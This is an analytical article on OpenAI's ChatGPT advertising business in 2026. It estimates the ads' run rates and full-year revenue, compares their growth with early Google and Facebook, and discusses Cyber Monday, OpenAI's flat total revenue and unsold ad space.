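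Nicholas Verity, whose agency Cleverly finds sales leads for other businesses, got no sales or sign-ups either and paused his campaign. OpenAI reported 57 clicks, but Google Analytics, a tool that counts visits to a website, recorded fewer than 20. At $4 a click, 57 clicks cost $228, or $11.40 per visit if only 20 people arrived. Verity suspected that OpenAI was counting some people twice. Daniel Johnson, a consultant who had tested the ads for a couple of clients, found mismatches in both directions, which looks more like unreliable measurement than systematic overcharging.

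These tests were too small to show that the ads didn't work. If 3% of the people who click on a shop's ads normally buy something, sixty clicks would produce no sales about one time in six by chance. Jaffray's result is evidence against a very good conversion rate, but not against an ordinary one.

The favorable evidence was no stronger. Evan Engler, who buys search ads for the agency Common Thread Collective, wrote that a new bidding option had given his ChatGPT campaigns a higher click rate than his campaigns on Google and Meta. He conceded that he spent very different amounts on each, and he did not publicly respond when Jaffray asked whether the clicks had led to sales. OpenAI's example was an online retailer that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads. OpenAI could pick that retailer from tens of thousands of advertisers, and the ads may not have been profitable. If the retailer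 keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $3 in sales leaves 90 cents, less than the $1 it spent on ads.

Larger advertisers mostly complained about missing tools. Rajeev Nair of the measurement company Lifesight told AdExchanger that his firm needed about six months of data to estimate how ChatGPT ads affected sales elsewhere. Until then, he expected advertisers to pay for the ads from test budgets. Test spending would explain how revenue grew tenfold while many advertisers remained unconvinced, as long as new ones arrived faster than disappointed ones left. OpenAI did not say how many had stayed.

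On September 1, The Daily Upside noted that Anthropic had promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and that the AI search company Perplexity had tried ads and dropped them. But it thought a growing ad business could support OpenAI's subscriptions and make its expected stock-market listing more attractive to investors. Ad revenue of $83 million a month equaled about 4% of the $2 billion in total monthly revenue that OpenAI had reported in March.

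### Google and Facebook at the same age

John Battelle, who had disputed the $100 million figure in April, was more impressed by $1 billion. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) estimated that OpenAI would collect $500 million from ads in its first full year. By his figures, that is about three times the $169 million Google collected in the first year after it launched AdWords, its self-serve ad system, and six times the $80 million Facebook collected after it launched its News Feed, with both companies' revenue adjusted for inflation.

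His estimate for OpenAI looks low. Even if the run rate had stayed at $1 billion after August, ads would have brought in $510 million to $580 million by the end of December, less than eleven months after they launched.

Battelle's figures for the other two companies need correcting. Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) gives revenue of $86.4 million for 2001, but only $66.9 million of that came from ads, and the rest came from licensing its search technology and from other products. American consumer prices have risen roughly 1.9-fold since 2001, so Battelle seems to have adjusted Google's total revenue for inflation. Ad revenue alone comes to about $125 million in today's money, and OpenAI's $500 million is four times that.

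Correcting the Facebook figure has the opposite effect. Battelle's $80 million is about $49 million in 2006 dollars, so it is probably the figure for 2006, the year the News Feed launched. In 2007, the first full year after that launch, Facebook's revenue was $153 million, or about $245 million in today's dollars. OpenAI's $500 million is only about twice that.

In the table, Google's years start with its first ads in early 2000 and Facebook's with the News Feed, as Battelle counts them, although Facebook had sold some ads before then. Google's figures for 2000 and 2004 come from totals in Publishers Weekly (2005), and Facebook's ad revenue from 2009 comes from its prospectus, as reported by MarketingCharts. Facebook's earlier figures are total revenue, which should be close to ad revenue, since ads made up 98% of the total in 2009.

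| Year of selling ads | Google | In 2026 dollars | Facebook | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Under $19 million (2000) | Under $37 million | About $49 million (2006) | $80 million |
| Second | $67 million (2001) | $125 million | $153 million (2007) | $245 million |
| Third | $411 million (2002) | $760 million | $272 million (2008) | $420 million |
| Fourth | $1.42 billion (2003) | $2.6 billion | $764 million (2009) | $1.2 billion |
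| Fifth | $3.2 billion (2004) | $5.5 billion | $1.87 billion (2010) | $2.8 billion |

Google first earned more than $1 billion from ads in its fourth year, and Facebook in its fifth. OpenAI's $1 billion, which ChatGPT reached in less than seven months, is a run rate, so it should be compared with when Google and Facebook reached that pace. Google's ads earned $539.8 million in the first half of 2003, a run rate of about $1.1 billion, a little over three years after its first ads. If Facebook's ad revenue grew smoothly between 2009 and 2010, it passed a $1 billion pace around October 2009, about three years after the News Feed launched.

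The date Google reached $1 billion a year depends on the accounting. CNN/Money (2004) reported in April, from Google's first filing, that its 2003 revenue was $961.9 million. The later filing gives $1,465.9 million. The $504 million difference equals 80% of what Google earned from ads on partners' websites, so the first filing had probably subtracted the partners' share. ChatGPT's ads are most like the ads on Google's own pages, which reached an annual pace of $1 billion only around the start of 2004.

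PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did* says Google took roughly four years to reach a pace of $1 billion a year. That is right for the ads on Google's own pages, but Google's total ad revenue reached that pace most of a year sooner. The article's text, citing Forbes, gives the same four years for a pace of $2.5 billion, which fits Google's total ad revenue in early 2004.

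Adjusting for inflation changes these times only a little. A pace of $1 billion a year in 2026 dollars equals about $540 million in 2002 dollars and $650 million in 2009 dollars. Google probably reached that pace in the autumn of 2002 and Facebook in the spring of 2009, about half a year earlier than without the adjustment.

Adjusting for the size of the online advertising market makes much more difference. Battelle writes that digital ads made up less than 5% of marketing budgets in 2001 and 6% in 2006, compared with more than 70% now. If total budgets have only kept up with inflation, Google's 2001 share of the online market would be worth at least $1.75 billion today, and Facebook's would be worth more than $900 million even on Battelle's low figure. Relative to the market, OpenAI's estimated first-year ad revenue was therefore smaller than either company's. The adjustment is crude, but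 it puts Google so far ahead that better data would probably not put OpenAI back in front.

OpenAI also started selling ads with a larger audience than Google or Facebook had when young. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users before OpenAI showed ads outside the United States, and over a billion by August. It was also more than three years old when it showed its first ad, and much of its apparent speed comes from that wait. Counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, OpenAI took about three years and nine months to reach a pace of $1 billion a year. Google took about four and a half years from its incorporation in 1998, or about four after adjusting for inflation, and Facebook took more than five.

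The $1 billion run rate was only about $1 a year for each weekly ChatGPT user, while Facebook's ad revenue in 2010 was about $3 for each of the 608 million monthly users it had at the end of that year. Many of ChatGPT's users lived in countries where OpenAI had only just begun to show ads, or showed none, so revenue per user could rise as the ads spread.

OpenAI could also copy a method that took Google two years to work out. Google began with a sales team that sold ads by the impression, added a self-serve tool in late 2000 and switched that tool entirely to charging by the click in early 2002. OpenAI went from selling by the impression to offering a self-serve tool with click pricing in three months, and its advertisers already knew how such a system worked.

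Battelle doubted that OpenAI could keep up this pace. He calculated that if its ad revenue grew as fast as Google's did in Google's first five years, it would reach $33 billion in 2030, $67 billion less than OpenAI had projected. Google and Facebook grew while companies were moving their ad budgets from print and television to the internet. That move is largely over, and Battelle put the combined share of digital ad spending held by Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple at 63%. OpenAI needs only a small share of existing budgets to make $1 billion a year, but it would have to take far more from those companies to reach $33 billion.

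Facebook's ad revenue grew 69% in 2011 because it delivered 42% more ads at an average price 18% higher, according to prospectus figures in infoDOCKET (2012). The number of ChatGPT ads grew much faster, but their price more than halved. If the price keeps falling as OpenAI adds ads, each additional $1 billion in annual revenue will require many more ads than the first did.

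## November and December 2026: $2 billion, a one-day $3 billion and OpenAI's flat total

At an AI industry event in early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that ChatGPT's ads had been bringing in $2 billion a year before the holidays and that the annual rate rose to $3 billion after the spike on Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported her remarks and cautioned that the higher rate might only be a holiday peak.

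The $2 billion is the better guide to the size of the business, and it is twice the rate that OpenAI announced on August 31. EconoTimes gives no date for it. If it describes November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, the run rate had doubled in about 12 weeks, growing 28% a month. Between March and August it had doubled every seven weeks. In dollars, though, growth sped up, from about $170 million a month between March and August to about $350 million a month in the autumn.

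### What Cyber Monday adds

ChatGPT's ads earned $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, a run rate of $3 billion a year. That was about as much as they earned in the whole month of March, and about 50% more than the $5.5 million they earned on an ordinary November day before the holidays.

Friar may have annualized Monday alone or the long weekend that began on Thanksgiving. The spike added about $2.7 million in revenue if she used one day, or about $14 million if she used all five. Either amount is tiny compared with a year's revenue, although the run rate rose by $1 billion.

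ChatGPT could have earned 50% more on Cyber Monday without showing more ads. Suppose a shop normally bids $4 a click and 0.68% of people click, so ChatGPT earns $27 per thousand impressions. On Cyber Monday the shop bids $4.80 because visitors are more likely to buy, and the click rate rises to 0.85% because more people are looking for bargains. ChatGPT then earns $41 from the same number of impressions. Both changes would fade once the sales ended.

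As AdExchanger had warned in September, run rates aren't much help when revenue is seasonal. Meta's ad revenue fell by 5% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, even though it was growing quickly from year to year.

ChatGPT's ad revenue may be growing fast enough to offset a drop of that size. If the run rate kept rising by 28% a month from $2 billion in late November, an ordinary day would bring in as much as Cyber Monday did by mid-January. A steady $3 billion run rate in the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be unsurprising, though Cyber Monday's revenue is poor evidence that ChatGPT will reach it.

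### OpenAI's total stops growing

In the same week as Friar's remarks, The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's total revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. According to Forlini, that was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

A figure 20% below expectations means OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. The $12.5 billion shortfall is more than six times the pre-holiday ad run rate. For ads alone to close the gap, their run rate would have had to reach $14.5 billion a year.

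The sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report, adds that neither individual nor business customers had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped. A spokesperson responded that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the run rate of the company's business sales had doubled in the third quarter.

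OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue makes the $50 billion figure plausible. Revenue reached $10 billion that quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. That is an annual rate of $40 billion. With growth that steep, September's revenue would have been well above the quarter's monthly average, so the annual rate could have reached about $50 billion by the end of the month.

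Ads at $2 billion a year were about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate, up from 0.4% in March. The $3 billion rate reflects one exceptional day or weekend of ads, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's ordinary $50 billion total, of which it would be 6%. OpenAI's total run rate rose by about $26 billion between March and November, and ads accounted for $1.9 billion, or 7%, of the increase.

The reported totals are too imprecise to show whether OpenAI's other revenue fell while ads grew. On a smooth path from $1 billion to $2 billion, the ad run rate would have been near $1.3 billion at the end of September, so ads added about $0.7 billion over the next two months. If the total was exactly flat, other revenue fell by the same amount. But $0.7 billion is only 1.4% of $50 billion, and both totals are round numbers from anonymous sources, so other revenue could just as easily have grown a little.

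Ad revenue also remained small next to OpenAI's cash burn. Forlini cites a report by The Information that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, or about $123 million a day. A year of ad revenue at the November pace would cover 16 days of that.

### Google and Meta in the third quarter

Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives Meta's advertising revenue for July to September as $63.1 billion, up from $50.1 billion a year earlier. Ads made up 98% of the $64.6 billion in total revenue that Meta (2026) reported. Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more per ad on average, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

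Google's total has to be added up from its three lines of ad revenue. Search and other brought in $63.35 billion, 12% more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). YouTube's ad revenue rose 9% (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). On partner sites, Google showed 14% fewer ads at prices 14% higher (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), so revenue there fell about 2% (0.86 × 1.14 ≈ 0.98).

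Using a quarter of each line's 2025 total as the base gives about $11.0 billion for YouTube and $7.3 billion for partner sites. Adding the published search figure brings Google's ad revenue for the quarter to about $81.7 billion. The estimate can't be far off, because search makes up more than three-quarters of it.

| | Late March | End of August | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads, run rate | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
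| Google ads, quarter × 4 | $309 billion | About $327 billion | About $327 billion |
| ChatGPT as a share of Google | 0.032% | 0.31% | 0.61% |
| Meta ads, quarter × 4 | $220 billion | $252 billion | $252 billion |
| ChatGPT as a share of Meta | 0.045% | 0.40% | 0.79% |
| OpenAI's total, annualized | $24 billion | About $40 billion | About $50 billion |
| Ads as a share of OpenAI's total | 0.4% | 2.5% | 4% |

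The March column uses first-quarter results for Google and Meta, and the other two columns use third-quarter results. The August percentages are therefore slightly lower than the 0.32% and 0.45% based on first-quarter results.

The November percentages are a little too high, because they compare ChatGPT's revenue in the run-up to Christmas with Google's and Meta's in the summer. Meta forecast total revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the fourth quarter. If ads make up 98% of the midpoint, its ad revenue will run at about $291 billion a year, and ChatGPT's $2 billion is 0.69% of that. The $3 billion is 0.92% of Google's third-quarter pace and 1.2% of Meta's, but those percentages are even less reliable, since Google and Meta presumably also earned more than usual on Cyber Monday.

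In late March, ChatGPT's ads earned in a day what Google's ads earned in 28 seconds and Meta's in 39 seconds, at the two companies' average first-quarter pace. By late November, a day of ChatGPT's ad revenue equaled about nine minutes of Google's and eleven and a half minutes of Meta's, at their average third-quarter pace.

### Dollars added

Comparing the growth in Google's, Meta's and ChatGPT's ad revenue over the same three months also accounts for seasonal differences. All of ChatGPT's ad revenue counts as growth because it had none in 2025. The run rates announced in March, August and December suggest that its ads earned about $0.2 billion from July to September.

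| Ad revenue added compared with the same quarter of 2025 | January–March | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.4 billion | About $7.6 billion |
| Meta | $13.6 billion | $13.0 billion |
| ChatGPT | About $0.008 billion | About $0.2 billion |

In the first quarter, Google added about 1,300 times as much ad revenue as ChatGPT, and Meta about 1,700 times as much. By the third quarter, the multiples had fallen to about 37 and 64. Most of that change came from ChatGPT's growth, but Google's ad revenue also grew more slowly, by about 10%, down from 15.5% in the first quarter.

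ChatGPT's ads can't explain much of Google's slowdown. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. If growth had stayed at 19%, Google would have earned about $4 billion more from search in the third quarter. Even if all the money spent on ChatGPT ads that quarter had come from Google search budgets, it would account for only about a twentieth of the difference.

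Google could still have lost some clicks to ChatGPT. Rijo reports that paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of 2026, while the cost per click rose 4% in both periods. Search revenue therefore slowed because clicks grew more slowly, not because of their price. But Sundar Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If people were searching more but clicking on fewer ads per search, the more likely causes are on Google's own pages, such as AI answers that leave less reason to click, or more searches that carry no ads.

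### What the ads earned in 2026

OpenAI has not said how much money its ads brought in during 2026, but the run rates it announced are enough for a rough independent estimate. If revenue grows by a constant percentage from run rate *a* to run rate *b*, the average run rate over the period is

average run rate = (b − a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula adds up the revenue along the whole growth curve and divides it by the length of the period. The result is always below the halfway point between *a* and *b*, because a business growing by a constant percentage spends more of its time near the bottom of the range. Between $100 million and $1 billion, for example, the average is $391 million, while the halfway point is $550 million. Multiplying the average by the number of days and dividing by 365 gives the revenue.

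| Period in 2026 | Days | Run rate | Average run rate | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | 45 | Zero to $0.1 billion | – | Under $0.01 billion |
| March 26 to August 31 | 158 | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.17 billion |
| August 31 to November 25 | 86 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1.44 billion | $0.34 billion |
| November 25 to December 31 | 36 | $2 billion to $3 billion | $2 billion to $3 billion | $0.20–0.30 billion |
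| Whole year | | | | $0.7–0.8 billion |

For the last period, the low estimate is based on revenue falling straight back to the pre-holiday pace, and the high estimate is based on every day until New Year's Eve matching Cyber Monday.

Other assumptions change the total only modestly. If the run rate rose in a straight line between the announcements, the year's total is $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion. If ads had already reached the $2 billion pace by the end of October, the total rises by about $40 million. The biggest risk is that OpenAI also annualized unusually good days in August or before the holidays, which would make the estimate too high.

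The estimate is about 30% of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI had told investors to expect for the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). To reach that target, ads would have to earn about $55 million a day from November 25 to the end of December, nearly seven times what they earned on Cyber Monday. EMARKETER wrote in an August headline that the $1 billion run rate put the 2026 target "within closer reach". The target was closer but still far away, as EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott pointed out at the time. OpenAI has not announced a new target.

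EMARKETER's own forecast for 2026 has held up better. The firm expected all standalone chatbots together to earn less than $1 billion from advertising in the United States, and ChatGPT probably earned less than that worldwide. Its forecast of $5.41 billion for 2030 now looks cautious. If even half of the $2 billion run rate came from the United States, ChatGPT alone was already earning at almost a fifth of the 2030 level in 2026.

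OpenAI's target for 2027 is $11 billion, five and a half times the November run rate, and it is hard to say whether the company can reach it. If the run rate keeps rising by the same dollar amount each month as it did in the autumn, ads will earn about $4.5 billion in 2027. If it keeps rising by 28% a month, they will earn about $16 billion, but the run rate would have to grow 19-fold in a year, which is implausible because growth has already slowed from 56% a month.

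EconoTimes gives a projection of about $35 billion for OpenAI's total 2026 revenue. This closely fits the reported figures, since the first three quarters add up to about $22.5 billion and a fourth quarter at a flat annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.6 billion. Ads would then supply about 2% of the year's revenue, half their share in late November, because they earned so little in the first half of the year.

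### Unsold ad space

Whether ads keep growing depends partly on what is limiting them, which in the spring was a shortage of ad space to buy. One agency in the pilot from the start told Digiday that the minimum commitments were "smoke and mirrors in hindsight". By June, executives described a user getting one ad with the first answer and another with the answer to a follow-up question.

OpenAI has since had the opposite problem, unused ad space in ChatGPT. It signed deals with the advertising technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill that space, three people told The Information for *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the companies' software to place ads on many websites and other digital platforms, and can now also use it to set budgets, enter bids and upload ads for ChatGPT.

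The deals suggest that OpenAI could show more ads than its own advertisers were buying. Demand was still growing, as the run rate doubled in the autumn and the number of advertisers reached 100,000 in October, but the supply of ad space had grown faster. Adding more space would do little to increase the number of ads sold per user without more buyers, so finding them had become more urgent than it was in March.

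Some of the unused space probably comes from expansion abroad. OpenAI can switch on ads in a new country within a day, but local businesses take longer to open accounts and write ads. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT's ad business had expanded to 89 countries in August, but that is probably a later count, since OpenAI gave a figure of more than 40 on August 31. Either way, many of these markets were only a few months old. Someone in a small country who asks about bicycle repairs may see no ad because no local bicycle shop has signed up.

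Extra bidders also raise the price of space that OpenAI could already sell. Suppose a bicycle shop is willing to pay $4 a click and is the only bidder on a question about brakes. In the usual kind of auction, it pays the minimum price, perhaps 50 cents. If a sporting goods chain then bids $3 through Magnite, and the two ads are equally relevant, the bicycle shop still wins but has to pay about $3. OpenAI earns about six times as much from that click, even though the chain buys nothing.

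But unsold space is usually the least valuable. Advertisers bid first for people who seem about to buy something, which leaves conversations less connected to any product. Middlemen also normally take a fee. If OpenAI fills much of its remaining space this way, the number of ads could rise much faster than revenue.

박 reports that OpenAI plans to extend the ads more widely. On December 6, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that the company wanted employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so OpenAI can earn more from them only by persuading them to subscribe or by showing them more ads or more valuable ones. More ads would raise revenue sooner, but they would also test users' tolerance more than the pilot did.
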